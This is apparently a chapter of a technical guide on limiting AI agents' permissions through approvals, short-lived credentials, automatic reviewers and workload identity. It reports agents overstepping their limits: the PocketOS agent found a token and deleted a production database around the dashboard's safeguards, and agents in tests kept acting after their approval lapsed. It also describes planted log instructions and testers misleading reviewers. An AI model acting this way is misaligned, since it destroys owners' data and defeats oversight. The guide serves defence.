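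E(a) = P(a) ∪ ⋃ E(b), taken over every principal b whose identity a can use.

Principal a can use b's identity if it can obtain a token for b or run code it chooses on a server that has b's identity. The definition uses E(b) rather than P(b) because b may be able to use a third identity. Google Cloud describes such chains, in which someone moves from one service account to the next across a company's projects.

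Suppose an engineer gave the staging server's service account permission to delete volumes in all three environments, for a clean-up job that nobody runs anymore. If the release agent can deploy any code in staging, it can deploy a program that deletes the production volume using that account. The agent effectively has ten permissions (7 + 3), although its role still lists seven. The storage service's records would attribute the deletion to the staging server's account.

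The best remedy is to take the three deletion permissions away from the staging server. The company can also let the agent deploy only versions that engineers have reviewed and a pipeline has built, so that the agent decides when to deploy but not what the code does. This restriction matters even more in production, where the servers need to read and change customer records. An agent that could deploy its own code there could erase those records even without permission to delete a volume.

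A permission can allow more than its name suggests. Google's signBlob permission lets a principal sign data on behalf of a service account. Since that data can be a request for an access token, the principal can also use signBlob to obtain a token for the account. On AWS, passing a role is also hard to trace because it creates no log entry of its own. Investigators have to look for it in the log entry for creating or changing the resource that received the role.

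### Who classifies an action, and where the check belongs

A tool's developer knows what its operations do in general. Railway's documentation described volumeDelete as permanent, which was enough for anyone to mark it as dangerous. But the developer can't know which of a customer's volumes contains the only copy of its bookings. The data's owner knows or can find out, and also bears the loss if the classification is wrong. Owners are busy, though, and most will never label everything. A sensible division is for the developer to set a cautious default for each operation and for the owner to relax it where the data is disposable.

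A model can also classify actions at run time. It can read the arguments and the conversation, and may detect a danger that neither the author nor the owner thought of. It may also get basic facts wrong. Abdelwahab observes that agents often fail to distinguish production from staging or misinterpret the difference, and a planted instruction could cause a model to treat a volume as disposable. The company therefore lets a model change an action's classification from routine to high-impact, which at worst causes a delay, but never from high-impact to routine.

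The service that controls a resource should enforce the classification, whoever makes it. Railway's dashboard asked for confirmation before deleting a project, collected changes for review before applying them, and delayed deletions. The PocketOS agent bypassed these safeguards by sending its request directly to the service. Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's own Model Context Protocol server, and claims that its fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue". That is true only if the agent has no other way to reach Railway. The PocketOS agent could run commands and had found a token, so offering it a safer set of tools would not have stopped it.

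Even a check inside the service has to cover every type of credential. In *API token cannot perform serviceDelete mutation despite personal token with broad capability*, a customer, brezzy1337, asked why Railway was refusing to delete a service. A Railway employee explained that the customer must have been using an OAuth token without administrator permissions. A personal token would have bypassed that check, so an agent that found one could avoid the restriction.

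The service also has the best access to current facts, such as whether a volume is in use, but it can't distinguish a deletion an engineer requested from one the agent initiated on its own. A person has to make that judgment, or the company has to limit the harm a mistaken deletion can do.

### Delayed deletion and backups

When a service delays a deletion, it hides the data and stops using it but keeps it for a fixed time. This changes the answer to the first of the five questions without relying on the agent's judgment. Google Cloud similarly recommends disabling an unused service account for a while before deleting it. An administrator can re-enable a disabled account with its permissions intact, but a new account with the same name as a deleted one gets a different identity and none of the old permissions.

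A delay helps only if somebody notices the deletion before the delay ends. A 48-hour delay that starts at 5 p.m. on a Friday ends at 5 p.m. on Sunday, before most offices reopen. When someone deleted a volume from Railway's dashboard, Railway emailed a link to restore it, which makes it more likely that somebody notices. The agent also must not have permission to shorten the delay.

Wiping a volume has the same effect as deleting it but may have no delay. In May 2026, muckenhammer-create (2026) asked for help on Railway's forum, in *Production Data Loss*, after accidentally replacing a production volume. An unnamed respondent replied that a deleted volume had 48 hours' grace but that nothing could be done about a wiped one. Abdelwahab's assurance that "this issue can't happen moving forward" therefore seems too strong, because an agent that wiped a volume to fix a credential problem could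 do the same damage as one that deleted it.

Backups protect against some losses that a delay doesn't prevent, provided they survive the loss of the original. Google Cloud's *About backups* describes copies that are stored independently of a volume and that customers can restore to a new one. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* still warns that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and advises customers to export copies elsewhere. An agent with a token for the whole account could also delete the storage that contains an exported copy, so it is safer to keep one with another provider, under a credential the agent can't find.

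Railway recommends practicing a restore and recording how long it took and how old the copy was. If the release agent's company made a daily copy at 3 a.m. and the agent deleted the production volume at 5 p.m., customers would lose everything they had entered in the 14 hours between. If restoring took three hours, they would also be without the product until 8 p.m. Deleting the production volume is therefore still a high-impact action, although the company could now survive it.

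## Temporary elevated roles and human approval

The release agent needs the production-deployer role to finish a release, but both permissions in that role are high-impact. If the role were always active, the agent could use those permissions at any time and for any reason. Just-in-time elevation instead grants an elevated role (one with permissions beyond routine work) for a single task and a short time, after which it expires.

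Temporary elevation of privileges is older than AI agents. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) gives the example of sudo, a Unix command that lets an ordinary user run a single task with greater privileges. Security specialists call the wider goal zero standing privilege, and *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) recommends it for agents, which would then hold no credential between tasks. The approach may suit agents better than people. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that companies settled for fixed roles because nobody could reset a person's permissions for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so a program can work out the necessary permissions when assigning the task.

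### From request to record

Suppose Dana asks the agent to release version 4.2. Luis, another engineer, has the approver role, and a separate program called a broker issues credentials for production. The release then takes seven steps:

1. The agent asks the broker for the production-deployer role, stating that it wants to deploy version 4.2 to production.
2. The broker checks the company's policy, including whether the agent may have this role and whether the version passed its tests.
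3. The broker asks Luis, who did not start the task, to approve or refuse.
4. If Luis approves, the broker issues a token that expires after 15 minutes.
5. The program around the agent's model attaches the token to its request, and the production service checks the token and installs the version.
6. The role lapses when the deployment finishes, or after 15 minutes at the latest.
7. The broker records who asked, who approved, what ran and how it ended, in a log the agent can't edit.

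The table shows who can use a production credential at each step and what happens if the step fails.

| Step | Who can use a production credential | If the step fails |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The broker | The broker rejects an incomplete request |
| Policy check | The broker | The broker refuses, and Luis never sees the request |
| Approval | The broker | A refusal, or no answer within ten minutes, ends the request |
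| Issuing the token | The broker, then the agent's program | The release doesn't start |
| Operation | The agent's program | The service refuses, and the agent reports this to Dana |
| Lapse | The broker | The token still expires after 15 minutes |
| Record | The broker | The broker issues no more tokens until it can write to the log |

An agent needs one credential to request another, which could defeat the purpose if the first one were powerful. In the design that *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes, the agent's everyday credential proves only which program is asking, and the agent gets the authority to act after the system has evaluated the particular request.

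While Luis decides, the agent has to wait. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes software that stops at the tool call, saves the tool's name, its arguments and the agent's stated reason, and sends them to a person. The work resumes from the same place when the person answers, however long that takes.

Products differ in how they handle an approval request that goes unanswered. In an unattended run of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a prompt can wait until someone opens the session and responds, according to the unofficial *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). *Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts* (2026), a blog post about OpenAI's coding agent Codex, reports that Codex denies an action if its automatic reviewer runs out of time. Treating silence as refusal is safer for production, because the servers may have changed between a request on Friday and Luis's answer on Monday.

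A refusal can also prompt the agent to look for another way to proceed. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, observes that agents do this by design. This may be harmless, as when the release agent deploys to staging instead, but the PocketOS agent was also working around an obstacle when it found the token it used to delete the database. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a partial safeguard for sessions in which a second model approves actions. Each refusal includes a reason and an instruction not to work around it. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in total, the software stops the agent and asks a person, or ends the run if nobody is available.

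If the role's token expires when only six of the ten production servers have the new version, customers may get different versions of the product from one minute to the next. To avoid this, the company's deployment service checks the token once, at the start, and then completes the approved deployment on all ten servers.

### One hour in 24

The production-deployer role adds two permissions to the agent's seven routine permissions. If the agent deploys four times a day and holds the role for the full 15 minutes each time, it can change production for 60 minutes a day, or about 4% of the time. With a standing role, it could change production at any time of day.

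The shorter time helps most against accidents outside a release and against stolen tokens. An agent that misreads a staging problem can't restart production unless a release is under way, and a token left in a file is useless after 15 minutes.

The risk has not necessarily fallen by 96%. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so 100 such requests could run in a row in 15 minutes. The release agent can't delete volumes, but it could install a faulty version or restart all ten servers at once. The damage can also outlast the role. If the agent installs a faulty version at 10:05, customers still have it after the role lapses at 10:15.

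The timing of an attack through text the agent reads also isn't random, because the agent has its extra permissions when it reads production logs to check whether a deployment worked. A line planted in those logs could therefore reach the agent during the 4% of the day when it can do the most harm.

### Approving an exact operation

If the token specifies only "production-deployer, 15 minutes", Luis has approved much more than he thinks. The agent could use it to deploy version 4.1 or restart working servers. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) contrasts this kind of access, which suits a human administrator opening a session, with a single-use credential that covers one signed description of an action.

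The approval has to name the target because agents sometimes choose the wrong one. In an example Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. *Intent Contracts* (2026) describes the same problem with requests to restart a service or remove a batch of jobs. If Luis sees only "cancel job", he can't tell that the job belongs to someone else.

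An approval should also specify the action's arguments exactly. Suppose Luis approves version 4.2 at 10:00, and at 10:05 Dana adds a last-minute change that a pipeline builds under the same label. At 10:10 the agent deploys code that Luis never saw, although his approval and the agent's request were both for "4.2". The approval should instead identify the version by a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from the version's contents. Changing the contents changes the hash, so the production service can detect the substitution.

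Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use failure because the facts change between the check and the action. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, examined 17 security advisories for since-fixed flaws in three agent products. In 12, the approval did not cover what the agent executed, even though nothing had changed since the approval. In the other five, the approval remained valid after a change that should have invalidated it, such as someone rewriting the approved script.

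Rechecking each fact just before an action isn't always enough. In one of Santos-Grueiro's examples, approval 3 covers version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket changes to version 8, and approval 4, which covers the new version, is later withdrawn. If the service checks separately whether any approval is still live and whether any approval matches the current version, approval 3 passes the first check and approval 4 passes the second, even though no live approval covers version 8. The service has to find a single approval that meets every condition, and check it in the same indivisible step as the change.

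Santos-Grueiro also tested whether models would stop by themselves after an approval lapsed. Although the prompt stated the authorization rule, all five models mostly completed their tasks when they were not told of the lapse, even when they could have looked up the approval's status. A timely notice prevented nearly all unauthorized actions by the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models, and fewer by Qwen and Gemma. In a separate coding test, GPT, Fable and Sonnet tried 12 times to publish to production after the owner had silently revoked approval. A service that checked only the code's version accepted all 12 attempts, while one that also checked the approval accepted none. In 11 cases, the agent then published to staging, which the instructions named as an authorized alternative.

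Two recent designs tie an approval to one operation in different ways. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, require the agent's proposal to be complete before anyone judges it, with no amount, recipient or target left to fill in. If the proposal satisfies the policies and the required evidence is valid, the system can issue a single-use grant for it. Just before execution, the system checks that:

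- the action is identical to the approved one;
- the policies and evidence are unchanged and still valid;
- the grant has not expired;
- nobody has used or revoked the grant.

If any check fails or is inconclusive, the system blocks the action. In their example, an approved transfer of 7,500 units of a digital currency to Alice fails if someone changes the recipient to Bob.

Wu and colleagues tested a small implementation for money transfers. It gave the expected result in 34 fixed cases and 15 checks of how grants change state. In each of 100 trials, they sent 32 simultaneous requests to use the same grant, and exactly one succeeded. All four authors work for the same security company, and they do not claim the software is ready for production. The tests show that the rules are precise enough to program, but not that a real company could route every transfer through them.

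Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, concentrate on keeping the secret away from the agent. The agent sends its usual request with a reference where the credential would go. A separate program, the custodian, holds the credential in encrypted form. It puts the request into a standard description o, which includes the target, the expiry time and the number of permitted uses, and generates a random value r that works only once. The authorizer, usually a person, sees the operation on their own device and approves it by signing

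β = H(label ‖ r ‖ H(o)).

H is a hash function, ‖ joins pieces of data, and the label is fixed text that marks the signature's purpose. The custodian recalculates β from the operation it is asked to perform. If anything in o has changed, β differs and the signature is invalid. The approval also carries a key the custodian needs to decrypt the credential, so a thief who copies the custodian's stored data can't use the credential. The custodian then performs the operation and returns only the result to the agent.

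A mediated call took 1.21 milliseconds on average, 0.76 milliseconds more than an ordinary call with a bearer token. The test used software in place of a physical security key and left out the time a person needs to decide. The mathematical proofs cover substitution of the operation and theft by the agent, but no proof-checking software has verified them. They also assume the authorizer's device shows the operation completely and accurately.

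If the company used SUDP, the agent would never hold the production token. Luis could sign one list containing the deployment and a single restart, since the protocol allows several operations under one signature. The agent could do only what he had signed for, still within the limits of the production-deployer role. But this would offer little protection if the agent could find another production credential, as the PocketOS agent did.

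### Four gates

Luis's approval is one of four checks a company can require before a high-impact action. They differ in who decides, when, and what can still go wrong.

| Gate | Who decides | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User confirmation | The person who gave the agent the task, beforehand | The user's own mistake or dishonesty |
| Second-person approval | Someone else, beforehand | An error both people miss, or collusion |
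| Emergency access | The person acting, with a review afterwards | Harm done before the review |
| Prohibition | Nobody can approve it for this principal | A legitimate need goes unmet |

Dana can catch an agent's misunderstanding of her request when she confirms its action. That is enough for her own test data, but a production release needs a second person to approve it.

Two-person approval goes back to separation of privilege, another of Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 principles. They observed that a lock requiring two keys is more robust than one requiring a single key, because different people or programs can hold the keys, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust can open it. Their examples were a bank's safe-deposit box and a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people give the correct command. The principle is broader than the formal separation-of-duty rule, because the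 second key can also be a condition that a program checks, such as whether a version passed its tests.

The agent's credentials and the approver's have to be separate in practice. If the agent runs on Luis's laptop and can use his logged-in browser, it can approve its own request. Luis should therefore approve requests using a device or security key that the agent can't operate.

Emergency access, often called break-glass access, is for cases where waiting for approval would do more harm than acting without it. Suppose production fails at 3 a.m. and Dana is the only engineer awake. The company lets her deploy a repair without approval, alerts the other engineers immediately, and has one of them review the log of her actions the next working day. The review can't undo a bad repair, but knowing she will have to explain her actions gives Dana a reason to be careful. That deterrent has no obvious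 equivalent for an agent, and an attacker could easily plant a false report of an emergency in a log the agent reads. The company therefore doesn't let agents use emergency access.

If an action is prohibited, no one can approve the agent's request to take it. No role available to the release agent lets it delete the production volume, so Luis can't be talked into allowing it. Such a ban can apply to the agent without applying to people. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes "hard denies", which the automatic reviewer is designed never to approve, for actions such as sending a company's code or secrets outside the company. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

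Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that irreversible tasks, such as deleting a database or sending an email, need stricter controls than reversible ones. This distinction is a reasonable starting point for choosing a control. Prohibition suits irreversible actions the agent never needs, and approval by a second person suits those it needs occasionally. Emergency access seems safest where the repair is easy to reverse.

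### Approval by habit

A serious objection to the two gates that rely on prior approval is that people stop reading what they approve. Anthropic reported in its engineering post that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August 2026 it put the figure at 97%. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them, so they were not approving everything without thought.

A high approval rate is by itself weak evidence that people approve requests out of habit, since most requests are harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that an automatic reviewer in OpenAI's Codex approved 99.1% of the requests it received, a rate that fatigue can't explain. Showing that people approve by habit requires evidence of how they respond to requests they ought to refuse.

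Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each coding session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automatic classifier, a model that judges whether to block an action, stopped 937 of the same commands (89%). About 17% of testers refused when the dangerous prompt came early in the session, but about 5% did after 50 or more other prompts.

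These results probably exaggerate how careless engineers are with their own systems, because the testers worked in an artificial environment where none of their own data was at risk. Each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, not the same people before and after they tired. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it was promoting the classifier as the new default. Even so, real engineers would have to be several times more attentive than the testers to catch half of the dangerous commands.

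Evidence from real projects points the same way but is less conclusive. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agent-written code on GitHub. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. The proposed changes had not become smaller, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. The authors can't rule out that the agents' code improved, in which case approving more of it would be sensible. Reviewing code is also slower and more deliberate than answering a prompt, so the study provides little evidence about how fast attention fades in a coding session.

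*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports of agents damaging files. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval of everything, and in 31 the approval prompt gave too little information for an informed decision. These are complaints, so they can't show how often either problem occurs. They suggest that constant prompts can lead people to turn off approval prompts altogether, which is worse than approving without reading. Both Anthropic and OpenAI found users with standing rules that let their agents run any Python command, which could include deleting files or sending data elsewhere.

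Approving less often doesn't always mean paying less attention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than newcomers, but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have been watching the work as a whole instead of judging each command.

### Fewer and better-informed requests

One way to ask people for approval less often is to run the agent in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and networks it can reach. Harmless actions can then go ahead without a prompt. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing reduced Claude Code's prompts by 84%, and warns that the approach depends on the sandbox having the right limits. Similarly, OpenAI advises Codex users who find that too many mundane actions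 need review to adjust the sandbox's limits before teaching the reviewer to approve those actions.

In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) propose showing the agent the downsides of each permission. The agent would start with few permissions and could acquire more within limits set by the owner. If two plans could complete a task, it could choose the one that needs less authority, and it could give up permissions it had finished using. This might reduce requests, but a planted instruction could also influence how the agent weighs the downsides, so the system would still have to enforce the owner's limits.

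OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that a user may approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session. Session-wide approval reduces interruptions but gives up the exact binding described above. It is reasonable for running tests but a poor choice for production deployments, where each version needs its own decision.

The remaining requests can contain better information. Most prompts show a raw command on one line, which may reveal little. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) runs each command in a sandbox first and gives an automatic approver a report of its effects. In one case, a user asked the agent to run a deployment tool, and the tool also overwrote the project's source code. In another, a routine database update deleted three tables, and the report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes. Claude Code's automatic mode had allowed both commands,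 which were exactly what the user had asked for. An approval tied to the exact command would also have allowed them, because the commands didn't show the damage that the programs they ran would do.

The reports had a median size of 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 for the full record of what the program did. Approval took a median of 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report, and the cost per task rose from 1.7 to 1.9 cents. The approver was a program, so these figures don't show how much a report would help Luis. A sandbox also can't reproduce everything that happens when real customers use a new version. For a release, staging can serve as the rehearsal, and Luis's request can include what changed and how the version behaved there.

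### Automatic approval

Another response is to let a model approve low-risk actions and stop dangerous ones. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by Codex agents inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 without review. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer alternative in four of those seven cases, so people had to answer three requests instead of 720.

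The reviewer also refused 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent did more than its user wanted. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer does not guarantee security, because testers found ways to mislead it.

Anthropic's classifier has two stages. A quick check flags suspicious actions, and a slower stage reasons about the flagged ones. Neither stage receives the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to influence the decision. In Anthropic's first published tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions that should have gone ahead. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. With only about nine misses, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For instance, it treated a user's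 request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's history.

Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that the classifier missed 81% of risky actions in an outside test with 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. Many of these actions were edits to files inside the project, which Claude Code allows without consulting the classifier. This report is second-hand, so readers should treat it with caution, and ambiguous requests are harder than typical work. Still, the gap between 17% and 81% suggests that a company should test an automatic reviewer on its own tasks before relying on a published error rate.

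Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production. But a reviewer who isn't paying attention may add very little to the classifier. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those. Requiring both to approve would have reduced the share of dangerous commands missed from 11% to 10.4%.

The release agent's company therefore lets an automatic reviewer refuse a production request but not approve one. It also tries to protect Luis's attention by letting the agent do routine work without prompts, so he gets four requests a day. At that rate, he would need more than 12 working days to see the 50 prompts that some testers saw in one session. His attention could still fade over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals by the same person, and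 a small team can easily do both.

This arrangement would be hard to maintain with many more agents. Tomašev and colleagues ask how many agents one person can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. If the company had 20 release agents, each deploying four times a day, Luis would receive 80 requests a day. At five minutes each, he would spend six hours and 40 minutes a day on approvals. The company would have to share the work among several approvers or release less often.

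## Human credentials, service accounts and workload identities

The release agent has an everyday credential, which it also uses to ask the broker for an elevated role. The company can choose among several kinds, which differ in whose permissions they carry, how long they last and how much a thief gains by copying them.

### Credentials that belong to a person

Dana signs in to a website with her password and a second factor, such as a code from her phone. The site then opens a login session and gives her browser a secret string to send with every later request. The second factor protects only the login, so anyone who copies the string can act as Dana until the session ends.

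A personal access token is a token Dana creates so that software can act as her. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* warns users to treat one like a password. When a command-line program asks for a username and password, Dana can enter the token as the password. GitHub doesn't use the username to check who she is, so the token is enough, without a code from her phone.

The token's permissions are

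permissions(token) = permissions(Dana) ∩ limits(token)

where ∩ keeps only what both sets contain. GitHub's older "classic" tokens have loose limits and reach every repository (a project's store of code) that Dana can reach. Its fine-grained tokens can cover chosen repositories and operations. If the company's other services offered tokens this precise, Dana could give the agent one with only its seven routine permissions. But the logs would still name Dana as the source of every request, and if she changed teams and lost access to staging, the agent would lose it too.

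A fine-grained personal access token on GitHub can last from one to 366 days, or indefinitely. According to GitHub's *New PAT rotation policies preview and optional expiration for fine-grained PATs* (2024), organizations limit these tokens to 366 days by default, but developers can create tokens without an expiry date for personal projects. GitHub also deletes personal tokens that nobody has used for a year, but this doesn't affect a token that an agent uses every day.

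### Credentials that belong to a program

An API key is a string that a service issues to a customer account or project. It often doesn't identify the person or program using it, so if 20 agents share a key, the service's log may record them all under one name. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* places shared keys at the lowest of five maturity levels. If a shared key leaks, every agent that has it is exposed until the company replaces the key everywhere.

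A service account has its own permissions, independent of any employee's. In the older arrangement, a program authenticates as the service account using a key stored in a file. The key usually works until somebody deletes it.

A GitHub App is a program registered with GitHub that an organization installs on its repositories. The app uses a private key to request an installation token, which lasts one hour and carries only permissions the app already has. The app can also request a token with fewer permissions or for only some repositories. NHS Digital's *Acceptable use of GitHub PAT and Apps for authN and authZ* explains that GITHUB_TOKEN, the credential that pipelines on GitHub get automatically, is an installation token.

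The private key is still a stored secret that must not leak. GitHub advises against generating installation tokens in programs that run on a user's device, where the key would be hard to protect. If the release agent ran on Dana's laptop, the company would have to keep the key elsewhere and pass only the one-hour tokens to the laptop.

A workload identity is an identity that a running program proves through its platform, without a stored long-lived secret. Because the platform started the program, it can confirm the program's identity to other services. Companies use the term differently. Microsoft uses it for non-human identities in general, according to Semperis' *How to think about Service Principals*. That wider meaning includes programs with a permanent key.

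The table compares the six arrangements for a program that Dana set up.

| Credential | Whose permissions apply | Usual lifetime | Second factor | What the log shows | If Dana leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password and login session | Dana's | Hours to weeks for a session | At login only | Dana | Both stop when the company closes her account |
| Personal access token | Dana's, within the token's limits | 1 to 366 days, or no expiry | Not when software uses it | Dana | The token stops when she loses access |
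| Bare API key | The account's or project's | Until someone revokes it | No | The key or its account | The key usually keeps working |
| Service account with a stored key | The service account's | Until someone deletes the key | No | The service account | The key keeps working |
| GitHub App's installation token | The app's | One hour | No, but creating it requires the private key | The app | The app stays installed and can get new tokens |
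| Workload identity | Those of the program's role or service account | Minutes to hours | No, the platform vouches for the program | The program's role or service account | The program keeps running |

CNOE's *GitHub App Authentication for the GitHub Agent* (2026), which documents an open-source agent, makes the same comparison between personal tokens and GitHub Apps. It lists the app's "offboarding risk" as none because the app does not belong to any one person. That rating is right only about the risk that the agent stops working when someone leaves. If Dana copied the app's private key before leaving, she could still create tokens with it, so the company should replace any stored key she had access to.

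### Identities and credentials

A service account is an identity and a token is a credential, so the common phrase "a service account instead of a token" confuses two separate choices. A program can use a token to authenticate as a human user or as a service account. The choice of identity determines whose permissions the agent has, but how long a stolen credential would work, and whether a thief could use it from another computer, depend on the type of credential.

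Suppose the release agent has its own service account and authenticates with a permanent key stored in a configuration file. If someone copies the file and the company doesn't notice for 90 days, the thief could read production logs and install old versions in staging throughout that time. The service account limits the thief to the agent's routine permissions, but it doesn't limit how long the stolen key works.

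The agent at PocketOS could have found a service account's key as easily as it found the token. The deletion's success would then have depended on the account's permissions.

A credential that expires after an hour shortens a thief's access, unless the thief can still reach the agent's machine and copy each new credential.

### An exchange without a stored secret

A program can get a short-lived credential without storing a permanent one if the platform that runs it confirms the program's identity. Cloud providers call this workload identity federation. Suppose the company runs its release agent as a job on GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running pipelines, from the repository "release-agent" in the GitHub account "example-co". The servers run at a separate cloud provider.

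First, an administrator gives the cloud provider a trust rule, which describes the jobs that may take on the agent's routine role. Each run of the agent then goes through these steps:

1. The job asks GitHub for an identity token. Its configuration has to allow this.
2. GitHub writes a statement about the job, signs it with GitHub's private key and returns it to the job.
3. The job sends the signed statement to the cloud provider and asks for the routine role.
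4. The provider checks the signature using GitHub's public key, then checks that the statement has not expired.
5. The provider compares the statement's issuer, audience and subject with the trust rule.
6. If everything matches, the provider returns a credential for the routine role that expires after an hour.
7. The agent's program uses the credential for its seven routine operations, and to identify itself when it asks the broker for the production-deployer role.

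The company does not store a key for the cloud provider in this process. GitHub has a permanent signing key, but neither the job nor the agent ever receives it.

The statement follows OpenID Connect, a common standard for proving identity between services. GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference* lists the statement's fields, and the table shows the four that matter most here.

| Field | Value for the release agent | What the check prevents |
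|---|---|---|
| Issuer | GitHub Actions | Accepting a statement from a platform the company doesn't trust |
| Audience | The cloud provider | Reusing a statement that was meant for another service |
| Subject | `repo:example-co/release-agent:environment:release` | Giving the role to a job from another repository |
| Expiry | Shortly after GitHub signs it | Using an old statement |

The word "environment" in the subject refers to a label that a GitHub job can use and that has its own protection rules. The label need not match the company's test, staging or production servers.

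The statement has separate fields for the repository, branch and environment, but if a job uses an environment, the standard subject names the environment and leaves out the branch. A trust rule that checks only the subject in the table would therefore accept the job from any branch that GitHub allows to use the "release" environment. To require the main branch, the company can restrict the environment to that branch in GitHub's settings or add the branch to the subject. Some receiving services can also check the branch field separately. For example, Buddy, a company that runs pipelines, lets customers combine conditions on the owner, repository and branch (*Trust Conditions for OIDC Identity Provider*).

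GitHub doesn't normally tell the cloud provider that a job has ended, so a cloud credential issued for an hour may still work for 50 minutes after a ten-minute job. ScrambleID's *GitHub Actions OIDC Federation Across Clouds* describes the credential as expiring when the job ends, or sooner, but a company shouldn't count on it expiring by the time the job ends.

The exchange shows the provider which job sent the request, but not whether the agent's model, a planted instruction or a downloaded program caused the job to send it. Anything running in the job with access to GitHub's token service can request the same statement.

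### When the trust rule is too broad

Suppose example-co has 40 repositories and the administrator doesn't want to write a rule for each one. Many providers allow a rule to contain a pattern, in which an asterisk stands for any text. The table shows who could obtain the agent's routine role under increasingly narrow rules, if the other fields match.

| Subject the rule accepts | Who can obtain the role |
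|---|---|
| Any subject from GitHub | A job in any repository on GitHub |
| `repo:example-co*` | A job in any account whose name begins with "example-co" |
| `repo:example-co/*` | A job in any of the company's 40 repositories |
| `repo:example-co/release-agent:*` | A job on any branch or pull request in the agent's repository |
| `repo:example-co/release-agent:environment:release` | A job that GitHub allows to use the "release" environment |

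The missing slash in the second rule is easy to overlook. An outsider could register the account "example-co-tools", create a repository there and run a job whose subject matches the pattern. GitHub would correctly sign a statement in which every field was true, and the provider would give the outsider the agent's role.

The third rule keeps outsiders' repositories out but still admits projects the administrator may have forgotten. For example, an engineer may have created a "demo" repository two years ago to try an outside tool, which still runs there every night. If someone compromises the tool, its job can take on the routine role, read production logs and deploy to staging. It can also request the production-deployer role from the broker, and Luis would see a request that appears to come from the release agent.

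The fourth rule lets unreviewed code run with the release agent's role. A coding agent that can push a branch to the repository could change the job's instructions on that branch and run them with that role. Requiring a review before merging would not prevent this, because the job would already have run.

A rule that checks the audience still needs to check the subject. GitHub suggests using the default audience, which is the repository owner's web address, to limit access to one organization's jobs. But GitHub also lets a job request a different audience, so an outsider's job may be able to request the one the company's rule requires. The audience identifies the intended recipient, so the rule has to use GitHub's description of the job to establish where the request came from.

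Even an exact subject could once match the wrong repository. If example-co gave up its account name, someone else could register it, create a repository called "release-agent" and get the same subject. To prevent this, GitHub adds permanent owner and repository IDs to the subject for repositories created after July 15, 2026. A subject might then begin `repo:example-co@123456/release-agent@456789`, and a new owner of the name would have a different ID.

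Older repositories keep the previous format unless the owner opts in, renames the repository or transfers it. If a company renames an old repository, its agent may no longer be able to get a credential, because the subject no longer matches the trust rule. The administrator should update the rule with the new numbers rather than replace the exact subject with an asterisk, which would also get the agent working again but would remove the protection.

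### SPIFFE

GitHub can confirm a job's identity because GitHub started the job. A company may also run hundreds of programs on its own servers that call each other, with no outside platform to confirm their identities. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard that lets the company do this itself.

Each program gets a SPIFFE ID, which combines a trust domain (often the whole company or one of its environments) with a path such as "release-agent". The program proves this identity with a short-lived, signed certificate or token.

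The release agent gets the document without a password. In SPIRE, a widely used implementation of SPIFFE, a small helper program runs on every server. The helper first proves which server it is on, for example with a statement signed by the cloud provider. When the release agent requests the document, the helper identifies the calling process through the operating system and gathers facts about it, such as which user account runs it. If these facts match the company's registration rules, the helper supplies the document and renews it before it expires.

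An agent with a certificate can identify itself to the deployment service and check the service's certificate in return. It proves its identity with a private key that it never sends over the network, so a thief who copies only the certificate can't impersonate the agent. SPIFFE's token form is a bearer token and lacks this protection.

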